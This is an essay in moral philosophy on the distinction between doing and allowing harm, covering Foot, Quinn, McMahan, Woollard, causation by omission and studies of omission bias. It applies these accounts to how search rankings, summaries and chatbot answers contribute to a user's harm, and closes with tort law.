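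Quinn counts what some objects do as part of a person's positive agency. Suppose you are on a train to rescue drowning people and you see someone tied to the track. You could stop the train, but you let it run because you want to arrive. For Quinn, you kill that person, because the train's movement serves your purpose. In his view, you would not have killed them if you had left the train running for some other reason and would not have minded someone else stopping it.

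According to Woollard, the obvious objection to Quinn's account is that he never says what makes something an action. We all recognise that pushing a boulder is an action and failing to help is not, but someone could describe the push as a failure to leave the boulder alone. The account also seems to count every active withdrawal of help as doing harm. In an example from McMahan, your accountant misunderstands you and is about to sign away a tenth of your income to save people in a remote, impoverished village, so you phone and tell him not to. The call is an action, but it seems to be a refusal of aid and not a killing. Quinn said that such cases might need special amendments to his account, but did not explain them.

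### McMahan and Woollard: whose barrier it was

McMahan concluded that removing a barrier to harm is sometimes doing harm and sometimes allowing it. A firefighter who moves his own net away from a falling man to catch two other people allows the man to die, while an enemy who takes the net away does harm. On McMahan's account, removing a barrier counts as allowing harm only if the person who removes it also provided it, and the barrier either still needs that person's efforts or has not yet started to work. The firefighter meets both conditions, because he provided the net and it has not started to work while the man is in the air.

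Critics reply that the enemy's malice may distort our judgment. To test this, Woollard compares two cases with the same motive. A private citizen needs a net to save his wife, who is trapped in another burning building. He still seems to do harm if he takes the jumper's net, but only to allow the jumper's death if he moves his own.

Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, therefore makes ownership central. She changes the village example so that the interest on your bank account has fed the village for a year without any effort from you. This aid is already working and sustains itself, so under McMahan's conditions, withdrawing the money would be doing harm. Woollard thinks you would only be allowing harm, because the money is yours.

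Her own account starts from Foot's sequences. An agent does harm if a fact about their behaviour is part of the harmful sequence, and allows it if every relevant fact about their behaviour is only a background condition. Facts that something is the case, such as "the boulder is rolling", are "substantial" and can belong to a sequence, while facts that something is not the case, such as "there is no wall", are normally background.

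Suppose that Bob has a snakebite and must drive to hospital, but his parked car is shielding Victor from a rolling boulder. Bob drives off, and the boulder kills Victor. Bob's driving is a substantial fact, but it affects Victor only by removing a barrier, so Bob allows the death. If the boulder had been too big for the car to stop, the driving would not have mattered. If the car belongs to Victor, however, Bob has removed Victor's own protection. Woollard counts the absence of that protection as part of the sequence, so Bob does harm. By the same reasoning, someone who secretly removes a skydiver's parachute does harm.

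The review *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* argues that the account in her later book seems unable to explain some clear cases of doing harm. Another difficulty is that the account depends on who owns a car or a net, which is a matter of rights. It therefore puts a normative fact into the definition, which Bennett was trying to avoid. Ownership also gives less guidance when the barrier belongs to a third person, as when the enemy takes the firefighter's net.

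Some philosophers treat removing a barrier as a separate category, enabling harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland's view that we can expect people to sacrifice the most to avoid doing harm, less to avoid enabling it, and the least to avoid merely allowing it. This fits the unease many people feel about removing barriers, but the enemy with the net still seems more like a killer than an enabler.

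The table applies the accounts to five cases. McMahan's account deals only with the withdrawal of aid or protection.

| Case | Foot | Bennett | Quinn | McMahan | Woollard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes a boulder at the victim | Doing | Doing | Doing | – | Doing |
| Does not block a rolling boulder | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing | – | Allowing |
| Moves own net before the jumper lands | Allowing | Doing | Doing | Allowing | Allowing |
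| Takes away the jumper's own net | Allowing, on the usual reading | Doing | Doing | Doing | Doing |
| Shoots the victim before a second assassin can | Doing | Allowing | Doing | – | Doing |

### Whether omissions cause anything

A simpler proposal is that people who do harm cause it and people who allow harm do not. But we hold people responsible when houseplants die or children cannot read, and their failure to water or teach seems to help explain the outcome. Standard theories of causation support treating such failures as causes. The plant would have lived if its owner had watered it, so the failure passes the but-for test. It also passes the NESS test and a similar one proposed by the philosopher J.L. Mackie.

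Ned Hall argues in his 2004 essay *Two Concepts of Causation* that people use the word "cause" for two relations, dependence and production. An effect depends on a cause if it would not have happened without it, which is the but-for test. A cause produces an effect if it helps to generate it through a continuous chain of events. The two relations usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first, her throw produces the breaking, but the breaking does not depend on her throw because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. In another of Hall's examples, Billy escorts Suzy's bomber in a fighter and shoots down an enemy pilot who would have shot her down, and she bombs her target. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but no continuous chain of events connects his shot to the target.

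Harm that results from an omission depends on the omission but is not produced by it. The plant's death depends on the gardener staying indoors, but nothing travels from the gardener to the plant. Hall's distinction between dependence and production therefore suggests that doing harm is producing it, and allowing harm is failing to prevent it when it depends on you. This is close to Foot's idea of a sequence.

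The legal philosopher Michael Moore argues in his 2009 book *Causation and Responsibility* that omissions are not causes. He holds that an omission is only the absence of an act, and an absence cannot bring anything about. He still thinks a person who watches a child drown can be blamed, because the death depended on that person's failure to help. But he regards such dependence as a separate and weaker ground for blame than causation. If he is right, doing harm is worse than allowing it because only people who do harm cause it.

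Schaffer replies that many ordinary killings work by disconnection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that in many guns, pulling the trigger essentially removes a barrier that was holding back the firing mechanism. The bullet can kill in the same way, by passing through the heart and stopping the blood supply, so that the brain dies because oxygen no longer reaches it. If causes must be linked to their effects by unbroken production, the gunman did not cause the death. Moore could accept this and say that dependence is enough to condemn the gunman. But then the difference between causing and depending no longer matches the difference between shooting someone and failing to save them, which it was supposed to explain.

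Disconnection is also a problem for Foot, because it makes firing a gun look like enabling. She could answer that a loaded gun in a drawer is not a fatal sequence already under way. Samuel Rickless makes a similar argument about a hangman who opens a trapdoor. Until the hangman removes that barrier, nothing threatens the prisoner in the way the fall already threatened the jumper, so opening the trapdoor starts the fatal sequence.

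Admitting omissions as causes leads to the opposite problem of too many causes. If the plant died because the gardener failed to water it, it also died because the neighbours, and everyone else who could have watered it, failed to. Bennett (1983), in *Positive and Negative Relevance*, describes a woman who dies in a fire at midnight and would have lived if anyone had telephoned and woken her. Bennett accepts that this applies to everyone who could have called her, and says that each of us is "negatively relevant" to millions of states of affairs. We escape blame because we had no reason to think that a call would save anyone. In his view, ignorance and lack of responsibility are excuses, which are separate from the question of how a person's conduct contributed.

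David Lewis, who developed the best-known counterfactual theory of causation, similarly accepted that all these omissions are causes, but thought we have no reason to mention most of them. This is consistent, but it makes "cause" a much weaker word. Even if a neighbour knew the plant was dying and walked past, people still tend to say that the gardener killed it, not the neighbour.

In *Causation by Omission: A Dilemma* (2005), Sarah McGrath argues that there is either no causation by omission or far more of it than anyone believes. Her solution is that an omission causes a harm only if the missing event would have prevented it and was normal, meaning that it was supposed to happen. Watering the plant was the gardener's job and nobody expected the neighbours to do it, so only the gardener's omission counts as a cause. These standards are not always moral. A heart is supposed to pump, so its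 failure to pump can cause a death without anyone having done wrong.

What causes what then depends partly on norms. This is awkward for anyone who wants to find the cause first and assign responsibility afterwards, since the gardener's responsibility has already helped to make the omission a cause. It also matters which norms count. Suppose that the guards at a prison camp have standing orders not to feed the prisoners, and everyone there expects them to obey. If "normal" means what people there expect, the guards' failure to provide food causes no deaths. If it means what decent people would do, the failure does cause the deaths, but we needed a moral judgment to reach that result. On Schaffer's contrastive view, norms still enter through the choice of the alternative with which we compare the omission.

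### Whether the distinction matters morally

James Rachels gave the best-known argument that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes to the bathroom intending to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and lets him drown. Jones seems no better than Smith. In *Killing and Starving to Death*, Rachels applies the conclusion to people who spend money on trivial things while others die for lack of food.

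Foot replies that Jones breaks a different duty from Smith but breaks it just as badly. People have rights against interference and rights to goods or services. Interfering typically needs more justification than withholding help, which is why the rescuers may leave someone to die in Rescue I but may not drive over someone in Rescue II. This difference matters only when there is a good reason to override one of the rights, and Jones had no excuse for refusing to help a child.

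Quinn points out that your right to keep the police out of your home is easier to override than your right to keep out ordinary citizens, since the police can get a warrant. Yet an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as one by a neighbour. Equal blame for the worst cases of doing and allowing harm therefore does not show that the two are equally easy to justify.

Even Shelly Kagan, who rejects the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing, thinks Rachels's argument fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he objects that it treats the moral status of an act as a sum, in which each factor always adds the same amount. Factors might instead multiply, for example, and then a factor that doubled the weight of one consideration would have no effect where that consideration was zero.

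Quinn also tries to explain why rights against interference should be stronger than rights to aid. If others may injure you whenever they would gain more than you would lose, you have no real say over your body, which then seems to belong to the community. Howard-Snyder objects that this supports having some protection but does not show that the protection should depend on the difference between doing and allowing harm. Any other division, such as stronger rights for the upper half of the body, would also give you some say. Woollard tries to answer this objection with the idea of imposition. Someone who does harm intrudes on what belongs to you, while a duty to prevent every harm would let other people's needs intrude on what belongs to you. She concludes that nothing can really be yours without both a constraint against doing harm and some freedom to allow it.

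In *The Limits of Morality* (1989), Kagan argues that no account of the distinction both matches our judgments and picks out something that matters. He offers counterexamples to several possible tests, including whether the victim would have been harmed if the agent had never existed. Suppose a king refuses food to his younger brother, who has squandered his inheritance and starves. If the king had never been born, the brother would have inherited the throne and lived, so the test implies that the king killed him, when he clearly only let him die. Woollard's account is partly an answer to this challenge, and it is more complicated than the tests Kagan rejected. A critic could reasonably ask whether it identifies a distinction that matters or was built to fit our verdicts.

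Bennett thinks his test shows that the distinction has no moral significance. If you are responsible for a disaster, the fact that most of your alternatives would also have led to it hardly reduces your blame. He explains our contrary intuitions by the fact that an order not to do something is usually easier to obey than an order to do something. The first excludes only a small range of behaviour, while the second confines you to a small range. Bennett compares being banished from Liechtenstein with being banished to it. When avoiding a harm is equally hard either way, he sees no difference between doing it and letting it happen. People who do not give to the starving therefore need another defence, and he suggests that we may give extra weight to our own interests and to those of people close to us.

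This argument is only as strong as Bennett's account of the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Foot and Woollard can agree that counting possible movements has no moral importance but deny that it captures this distinction. Sassan's case gives them some support, since a test that doesn't count a shooting as doing harm is probably tracking a different distinction.

The trolley problem is a difficulty for those who give the distinction great weight. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can switch it onto a track where it will kill one. Most people think the bystander may do so, even though this means killing one person rather than letting five die. Foot answers that diverting a fatal sequence of events is a special case because the bystander does not start a new one. Frances Kamm defends the distinction by putting five people on each track. If killing were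 no harder to justify than letting die, the bystander could choose either track, but it seems clear that they must not turn the trolley. Turning it towards one person may therefore be permissible because saving the larger number outweighs a real objection to killing.

McMahan ended his article with a doubt of this kind. When someone must choose between killing one person and allowing two to die, he found it hard to believe that how the agent acts on one occasion matters more than all the additional life that will be lost.

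### The evidence on omission bias

Psychologists use the term omission bias for the tendency to judge harmful acts more severely than equally harmful omissions. Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron tested it in a 1991 study, *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice*. In one of their stories, a tennis player wants his opponent to fall ill and knows that he is allergic to an ingredient in a restaurant's salad dressing. In one version the player recommends the dressing, and in the other he says nothing when the opponent orders it. Most participants who saw a difference thought recommending it was worse. A 2022 meta-analysis by Siu Kit Yeung, Tijen Yay and Gilad Feldman covered 21 samples and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with some signs that studies showing no effect had gone unpublished.

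The effect seems to be real, but calling it a "bias" assumes that people who show it are mistaken. Foot and Quinn would expect most people to distinguish between doing and allowing, so these results are not evidence against their views. The tennis story is a slightly better test, because the player's intention is equally bad in both versions and speaking up would have been easy. But defenders of the distinction could say that a recommendation makes him part of the sequence of events that leads to the illness.

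Vaccination gives critics of the distinction a stronger case. In a 1990 study, *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, Ilana Ritov and Baron asked people to imagine a disease that kills 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevents it but can itself kill. Many would refuse the vaccine even if it killed fewer children than the disease. If the vaccine kills 5 in 10,000, refusing it doubles a child's risk of death. The arguments from rights do not justify this preference, so some people apply the distinction where its best defenders would not. Foot and Quinn object to injuring one person to benefit others, but here the same child faces both risks and would be better off with the smaller one.

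Wording can also change which outcomes people treat as harms. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a disease expected to kill 600 people and asked respondents to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. When the certain outcome was described as "200 people will be saved", 72% chose it. When another group read the same outcome described as "400 people will die", only 22% did. Some philosophers infer that our intuitions about doing and allowing come from a general dislike of losses. Kamm answers with a case in which everyone stands to lose. A driver is taking five healthy people to get anti-venom before poisonous snakes reach the town, and one healthy person is blocking the road. It still seems wrong to run that person over, so a dislike of losses cannot be the whole explanation.

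The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also cites 2008 experiments by Fiery Cushman and colleagues, which indicated that people's moral view of an act affects whether they describe it as doing or allowing. If people call the enemy's removal of the net a killing partly because they already condemn him, the example is weaker evidence for any theory that uses it to show why he deserves condemnation. Woollard's pair of cases, in which a man moves a net to save his wife, avoids some of this problem because his motive is the same in both. But a reader who disapproves of taking someone else's net could still be calling the act a killing because of the theft.

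## Classifying what a ranked list or a written answer does

Philosophical accounts of doing and allowing harm use examples of people who push boulders, fire guns or move safety nets. Philosophers have seldom applied them to search engines, feeds or language models. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi's *Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges* sorts the ethical problems of these systems by whether they make someone worse off or violate someone's rights, and by whether the damage is immediate or a future risk. Howard's *The Ethics of Social Media* (2024) treats platforms as accomplices of users who post harmful speech. The closest work on the distinction itself is about vehicles. Woollard's *The New Trolley Problem* examines what doing and allowing harm mean when a driverless car hits one person or fails to save another.

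The verdicts below therefore extend each account to cases its author did not discuss, and some authors might reject them. The starting assumption is that an operator does whatever its system does, just as we say a driver hit a pedestrian when the car did.

### Five events and five accounts

Each of these events is a variation on the drug example:

- The system puts one of the four "safe" pages first in a ranked list.
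- An update to the ranking program moves a pharmacist's warning from second place to ninth. The user reads only the first three results, and no other warning is clear enough to stop them.
- A page describes both drugs and warns against combining them. The written answer repeats the description and leaves out the warning.
- The written answer says that the drugs are safe if the user takes them four hours apart, which no source says.
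- The system refuses to answer medical questions.

Each time, the user takes both drugs and ends up in hospital, but would have stayed well after reading a clear warning.

| Event | Foot | Bennett | Quinn | McMahan | Woollard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False page first | Doing: the page starts the user towards the pills | Doing: only a third of possible orders put a false page first | Doing: ranking the page first is an action | – | Doing: positive facts link the ranking to the pills |
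| Warning moved to ninth place | Allowing: the update removes an obstacle | Allowing: three quarters of possible orders leave it unread | Doing: the update is an action | Allowing: the operator withdraws its own help | Allowing: the position belonged to the operator |
| Warning left out of the answer | Allowing: the answer fails to stop the harm | Allowing: most short summaries would leave it out | Allowing: the direct contribution is a failure to warn | Doing, if the answer takes the place of the page | Allowing, unless people take it for granted that summaries keep warnings |
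| Claim that no source makes | Doing: the claim starts the user towards the pills | Doing: few possible answers make this claim | Doing: writing the claim is an action | – | Doing: positive facts link the claim to the pills |
| Refusal to answer | Allowing: the system fails to stop the harm | Doing: two thirds of possible lists put a warning first | Allowing: refusing is a failure to help | – | Allowing: the harm needs nothing from the operator |

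The system invented the claim that the user should leave four hours between the drugs, and four of the five accounts classify this as doing harm rather than allowing it. The fifth, McMahan's, covers only the withdrawal of protection, so it doesn't apply.

Foot's verdict on the false page depends on what the user would have done without it. If the user would not have taken the second drug without the page's reassurance, the page started the harmful sequence. But a user who was about to take both pills before searching was already in danger, and the page only failed to stop that user. The table assumes the first case.

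Only 30 in 10,000 users who see the page first end up in hospital, but an operator cannot settle the classification by arguing that the page merely raised a risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who puts small amounts of poison in a victim's meals can kill, even if the poison had a 20% chance of failing. Bennett is more cautious about low probabilities. He says that if he opens a railway gate, which raises your chance of being hit by a train from 0 to 10%, and a train then hits you, he has not killed you. But he still counts his contribution as positive.

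The accounts give different answers about the moved warning because moving it resembles moving a safety net. McMahan's conditions seem to hold, since the operator provided the position, has to provide it again for every search, and withdrew it before this user had read anything. A critic could reply that the pharmacist provided the warning, so the operator is more like the enemy who takes away the firefighter's net. That reply seems too strong, because the pharmacist's page is still on the web and the operator controlled only its place in the list.

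Quinn's verdict also depends on how the warning came to be in ninth place. If it had always been there, the operator would only have failed to promote it. Two users could then see the same list and suffer the same injury, yet the system would have done harm to one and allowed harm to the other.

Woollard thinks it matters who owns a protection, but a protection can also count as the victim's if someone with authority has allotted it to them. Suppose a hospital sets up an alert service for its patients and the operator's update silences the alerts. The patients could then say that the operator had taken away something of theirs, and the update would look like doing harm.

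For the warning missing from the summary, the question is what readers expect. Woollard counts a negative fact, such as the absence of a warning, as part of a harmful sequence if it contradicts something everyone takes for granted. If people take for granted that a summary of a medical page will keep its warnings, the missing warning is part of the sequence, and the system does harm by leaving it out. Google's notice that its summaries make mistakes works against this expectation, but a reader could accept that summaries contain errors and still expect them to include the most important sentence on the page.

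McMahan's account also supports the same verdict. The page's author had supplied a protection, the warning, and the summary may have kept the user from reaching it. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, some people opened no outside page because a summary was there. The summary blocked the warning for users like these, but not for users who would never have opened the page.

### Bennett's test and the number of false pages

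Bennett's test depends on what share of the possible ways of behaving would have led to the same result. For a ranked list, these can be the possible orders of the pages. Twelve pages can appear in 479,001,600 orders, and a "safe" page comes first in exactly a third of them. Suppose this user takes the drugs only if a "safe" page comes first. The other two thirds of the orders would have kept the user out of hospital, so by this test the harm happened because of something the system did.

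Now suppose that eight of the twelve pages are false. Two thirds of the orders put a false page first and so would have sent the user to hospital. The system shows the same page in the same place, but under the test the harm now counts as happening because of something the system did not do. Sellers of drug A could change this result without the operator's help by putting up twelve more copies of the "safe" page.

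The same reasoning explains the odd verdict on refusing. When four pages are false, most possible lists would have protected the user, and refusing is among the minority of options that would not. Refusing therefore counts as doing harm, as it does when Henry sets off an explosion by keeping still. When eight pages are false, refusing counts as allowing harm instead.

It is hard to believe that an operator's responsibility should change in this way, because the patient, the page and the program are the same. If it did change, the operator would benefit from other people's efforts to mislead its users. Sepielli lays out Bennett's argument in *How to Challenge Common-Sense Morality*. One premise is that doing harm corresponds to having few harmful alternatives, and allowing harm to having many. Another is that having few is no worse than having many. The drug example gives a reason to accept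 the second premise and reject the first, because the number of false pages seems irrelevant to what the system did to this user.

The number of false pages can still be relevant to blame. Bennett compares the distinction to a signpost, because someone who contributes to a harm only by failing to act is less likely to have known about it or been able to prevent it easily, and these facts affect blame. A program that follows the majority of pages will be right when four are false and wrong when eight are, so the operator can reasonably say that the error was harder to catch in the second case. But if one of the four remaining warnings comes from the national drug regulator, the error might have been easy to avoid even though most pages were false. The number of false pages should therefore count as evidence about whether the operator took care, but it should not decide whether the system did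 harm.

The test also needs a way of counting alternatives. Bennett designed his method for bodily movements, which have objective measures of speed and direction. He admitted that he could not say whether "shocking pink" and "royal blue" are equally specific descriptions of a colour. The possible orders of a fixed set of pages are easy to count, since each is as specific as any other. But a search engine chooses from billions of pages. If we count every list it could have assembled from its index, almost none has a page about these two drugs at the top, so ranking a "safe" page first counts as doing harm, however many of the twelve pages are false.

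Written answers are even harder to classify. One approach is to count possible extracts. Suppose a page has ten sentences, one of which is a warning, and the answer repeats three of them. Of the 120 ways to choose three sentences, 84 leave out the warning, so the omission counts as allowing harm because most extracts would also omit it. If the answer repeats seven sentences, only 36 of the 120 possible extracts leave out the warning, so the omission counts as doing harm. This result is plausible, because a summary that keeps most of the page but drops the warning looks more like suppression than brevity.

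Another approach is to ask a model the same question many times and count the answers it gives. Under this approach, a model that makes a false claim in 18 of 20 runs would be allowing the harm, while one that makes it in 2 of 20 runs would be doing the harm. The less reliable model would, perversely, get the milder verdict.

### Promoting one page demotes another

When a system moves a false page up a ranked list, it moves at least one other page down, and that page may be a warning. The same list can therefore be the first event in the table and also closely resemble the second. On Foot's account, it does harm under one description and allows harm under the other.

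To separate the two, we can ask what would have happened if the top result had been an irrelevant page, such as a history of the company that makes drug A. A user who would still have taken both drugs needed a warning and did not get one, while a user who would not have taken them went to hospital because of the false page.

The invented rates from earlier can be used to estimate how many users are in each group. The rate is 30 hospitalisations per 10,000 people when the "safe" page comes first and 6 when a warning does. If an irrelevant page leaves the rate at 20, as it would be with no system, the false reassurance accounts for 10 of the 24 extra hospitalisations and the missing warning for the other 14. If reassurance protects nobody, the list did harm to about 10 people in every 10,000 and allowed harm to 14. Researchers could measure this split by showing three groups of users these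 different pages first.

Howard describes a similar effect on social media. When a platform fills someone's feed with harmful posts, it also crowds out the posts that answer them. He counts both as parts of the harm that amplification does. That is reasonable for deciding what a platform owes its users, but it obscures a difference between the two that matters to anyone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it.

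*Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* examines how platforms distribute attention. If positions in a list are shares of a scarce good, the pharmacist and the patient could complain that the operator distributed them badly without proving that anyone took something away. This avoids the classification problem but changes the question from harm to fairness.

### When no output counts as doing nothing

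A person can usually stand aside, but a search engine that receives a query has to return something, even if only an empty page or an error message. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm thinks we should tell doing from allowing by asking what would happen if the agent did not intervene, except in cases of overdetermination. For a search engine, "not intervening" could mean refusing to answer, listing pages at random or repeating yesterday's list.

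An outage may be the most natural comparison. The philosopher Alan Donagan proposed something similar for people, comparing the actual outcome with the one that would have followed if the agent had let nature take its course. During an outage, the user in the first event would not have read the reassuring page, and the user in the fourth would not have read the invented claim, so the system did harm in both. The other three users would not have received a warning during an outage either, so the system allowed harm to them. Most people would probably reach similar verdicts.

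But the outage test fails when someone else is ready to do the same thing, just as Bennett's test fails when Baxter is ready to shoot in Sassan's place. During an outage, many users would go to a competitor. If the competitor's list has the same false page at the top, the test implies that neither company did harm.

Bennett's objection is different and concerns how much the verdict matters. If you could have prevented a harm and did not, your choice is part of how it happened, whereas you have nothing to do with a harm if you do not exist or cannot act. An operator that leaves out a warning is therefore in a different moral position from one whose servers are down, even if the outcome for the patient is the same.

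### Single outputs and the policies behind them

When a search program ranks a warning ninth, it follows a formula that people at the company chose. Choosing a formula that ignores whether a post is true, as X's does, is an act, even though the low ranking looks like an omission on the day of the search.

Judging the policy instead of the output still leaves open whether the company acted or failed to act. A critic can say that the company adopted a formula that rewards popularity, and the company can say that it did not add a term for accuracy. Both statements describe the same decision.

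Woollard suggests why the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters less for a machine than for a person. A person has to act to save a child from a pond, but not to walk past. A programmer has to give a driverless car some instruction for an emergency either way, and telling it to act takes no more agency than telling it not to. Woollard's case for letting people allow some harm depends on their claim to their own bodies. A car without passengers has no such claim, and its owner's claim to keep it from being used is much weaker. A society could therefore require empty cars to minimise deaths whenever they can, as a condition of using the road.

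The same reasoning applies to search engine answers. Regulators could require operators to include known warnings in medical answers, and an operator could not object that this requires a personal sacrifice from anyone. So even if leaving out a warning only allows harm, the operator has a weaker excuse than a bystander would. It could still object that the rule is technically difficult or has bad effects elsewhere, such as patients seeing so many warnings that they stop taking medicines they need.

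Time also complicates the classification. Suppose an operator launches a ranking program in January, a pharmacist reports in June that a "safe" page is at the top, and the operator does nothing. In June, the operator only fails to correct an error, but it is an error the operator made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case in which a woman poisons a teapot in the morning and can still warn the victim before he drinks in the afternoon. Nathan Hanna says if she keeps quiet, she allows herself to have killed him.

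Hanna thinks the poisoner's silence falls between doing and allowing harm. The poisoner must warn her victim even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead, although someone who only had to choose whom to rescue should save the five. But suppose five people are about to drink the tea, and she can reach them only by driving over an innocent person lying unconscious in the road. If silence were as bad as killing, she should kill one person to avoid killing five, yet driving over that person still seems wrong. Ingmar Persson doubts that such a middle category has a good justification, because it requires us to care especially about our own wrongs while also treating our present conduct as more important than our past conduct.

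If Hanna is right, the operator in June has a stronger duty to correct its own list than to point out the same error in a competitor's. Howard reaches a related conclusion about social media. An ordinary duty of rescue can require a platform to remove dangerous posts it learns about, but it does not require the platform to look for them, just as having to rescue a drowning child does not mean having to hire a network of lifeguards. Howard bases the more demanding duty to look on the platform's own part in spreading the posts.

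### Systems without intentions

The verdicts so far assume that an operator does whatever its system does. A critic could say that neither the program nor the company acted. Lightning can kill someone without violating their rights, and perhaps a false answer is more like lightning than like a lie. Quinn's account is especially open to this objection, because it depends on the difference between acting and failing to act, and philosophers usually think that actions require intentions.

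Woollard describes how far philosophers disagree about machines. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves argue that acting for a reason requires beliefs or desires, that these require consciousness, and that machines will lack consciousness for at least the immediate future. They consider autonomous machines more like natural disasters than people. Christian List thinks a driverless car could have beliefs and goals in roughly the way a company does, and that engineers could design one to make moral judgments. Sven Nyholm thinks there may be no clear answer in some cases, and that we may have to decide how to regard these machines.

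Quinn offers a way around the problem. His train example implies that people can do harm through an object that they control and that serves their purpose. Whether this applies to a ranked list depends on why the false page is at the top. The ranking serves the operator's purpose if the page is there because people click on it and the operator earns money from clicks. But if the page is there because of a bug that the operator would gladly let someone fix, the ranking serves nobody's purpose, and Quinn would presumably not count it as something the operator does.

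Woollard rejects this combination of control and intention. If a log is rolling towards my enemy and I could stop it but let it hit him because I want him hurt, I control the outcome and intend it, but I only allow the harm. A driver who is too frightened to swerve when the car skids towards a pedestrian does harm without intending anything, because we treat the car as an extension of the driver's body.

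By this reasoning, an operator could do harm through its search engine without intending any particular ranking. But our habits of thinking about drivers took time to develop, and Woollard says in *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* that we have no settled understanding of driverless cars. We have no settled understanding of systems that select information either. Woollard thinks we may need new conventions about when a company counts as doing what its machine does, and that some conventions would be better than others.

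One reason to prefer a convention that includes machines is Kamm's observation, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a human can. Arguments for the distinction that start from the victim's rights therefore still seem to apply, while arguments that start from the agent's own point of view may not. A patient whom a false answer sends to hospital has the same claim over their body whether or not there was any intention behind the answer.

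AI companies already give their models instructions that depend on a similar distinction. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces guidance in which Anthropic tells its model Claude to weigh whether it would cause a harm directly or help a human who causes it. The guidance adds that a more distant contribution is not good either, and it mentions how likely, severe and widespread the harm is and whether someone deceived Claude. It can be useful without settling whether Claude has intentions. But the distinction fits misuse better than error. In the drug example, nobody is trying to hurt anyone, and the user takes the pills because they believe the answer.

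### Pointing and asserting

The most serious argument that a ranked list neither does nor allows harm is that the system only supplied an opportunity for it. A library catalogue lists good and bad books, and we would not normally say that it poisoned a reader who followed a bad one. Similarly, the author of the "safe" page made the false claim, the user decided to open the page, and the system only showed where it was. The experiments on search rankings are consistent with this argument, since the order of results seemed to influence people mainly through the pages they chose to open.

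This argument is strong against the claim that a list lies to its users, but weaker as a defence against all responsibility, since the system may still have enabled harm. Matthew Hanser calls removing a barrier "preventing people from being saved" and thinks it is morally equivalent to allowing harm, unless the victim needed something that did not belong to the agent. Timothy Hall describes it as denying people resources, and his verdict depends on who had a right to them. These categories fit the warning ranked ninth better than the false page ranked first, because nobody needed the false page.

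Howard's view fits the false page better. He thinks a company can be complicit in wrongdoing simply by supplying a space where people will foreseeably commit it, as when the owner of a parking garage refuses to install lights. Amplifying a harmful post makes the contribution larger, much as selling a terrorist a bigger gun does. Complicity normally requires a wrongdoer, and whoever wrote the "safe" page may have made an honest mistake. But Howard also argues that some speech becomes harmful only when a platform collects and amplifies it. If the speakers could not have foreseen this and the platform could, he regards the platform as the only wrongdoer. A blogger who misunderstands a drug label and has ten readers poses little danger, but a system that shows the post to a million people who have both drugs at home poses much more.

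An operator can also be open to criticism that does not depend on harm. In the abstract of the talk *The Ethics of Amplification*, Howard (2025) argues that platforms have a civic duty to support citizens' moral and civic capacities, which requires more varied criteria for promoting political content. A feed could fail in this duty without harming anyone.

A written answer is harder to describe as pointing, because the user reads a claim that the system composed. When a person says "yes, it is safe", they assert it, and listeners can hold them to it. Whether a chatbot can assert anything is controversial. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) notes that assertion seems to require an intention, so a model without intentions would produce at most "quasi-assertions". But it adds that the speaker's attitudes may not affect how listeners learn from what they hear. It quotes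 the question of why an airport loudspeaker announcement would be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does.

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, reject the views that chatbots assert by proxy or only within a kind of fiction. Drawing on how assertion develops, they propose that chatbots make "proto-assertions". For judging a harm, the label matters less than what the reader can do with the text. A reader can check who wrote a bad page and dismiss it, but an invented claim in a written answer has no author to check except the system itself. That is a good reason to treat composing a claim as an act by the system, even if it falls short of full assertion.

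A ranked list can present claims as well as point to sources, even when a model has written none of the text. A link titled "Drug interactions" only points to a page, but one titled "Yes, drugs A and B are safe together" puts the claim on the results page, where the user can act on it without opening anything. Agarwal and Sen's experiment suggests that many users may read only the words on the results page.

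In a snippet, the short extract under each link, the system chooses which of the source's words to show. If a page says "Drugs A and B are safe together in animals but have killed people" and the snippet stops after "together", the snippet makes a false claim using only the source's words. Leaving out the warning (the third event in the table) has then produced a false statement (the fourth). In the summary that repeated a description of the two drugs, by contrast, the remaining text was true but did not answer the user's question.

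Presentation also affects the classification. A system that shows an accurate extract from a "safe" page in a box above the results, or reads it aloud through a voice assistant, offers the extract as the answer, even though the source wrote the words and made the error. Adding "according to one website" moves the output back towards pointing, if the website really says it. Linking a sentence to a page that does not support it has the opposite effect, because it makes the system's own claim look like someone else's.

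## How courts decide whose act it was

Tort law also distinguishes doing harm from allowing it. Misfeasance is conduct that puts someone at risk, such as careless driving, and nonfeasance is a failure to protect someone from a risk the defendant did not create. People who act must generally take reasonable care not to injure others, but bystanders usually have no duty to help. In most US states, for example, a strong swimmer has no legal duty to rescue a drowning stranger.

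The usual reasons for this rule resemble arguments that philosophers make. A duty to help others can take over a person's time, whereas a duty not to injure them leaves that person free to do almost anything else. It is also hard to choose a defendant when a hundred people on the beach could have saved the swimmer. Some countries go further. Germany, for example, makes it a crime to refuse reasonable help in an emergency. American courts recognise exceptions. A hotel must help its guests, a school must help its pupils, and someone who starts a rescue must carry it out carefully. A person who created a danger must try to limit it, even if they were not at fault.

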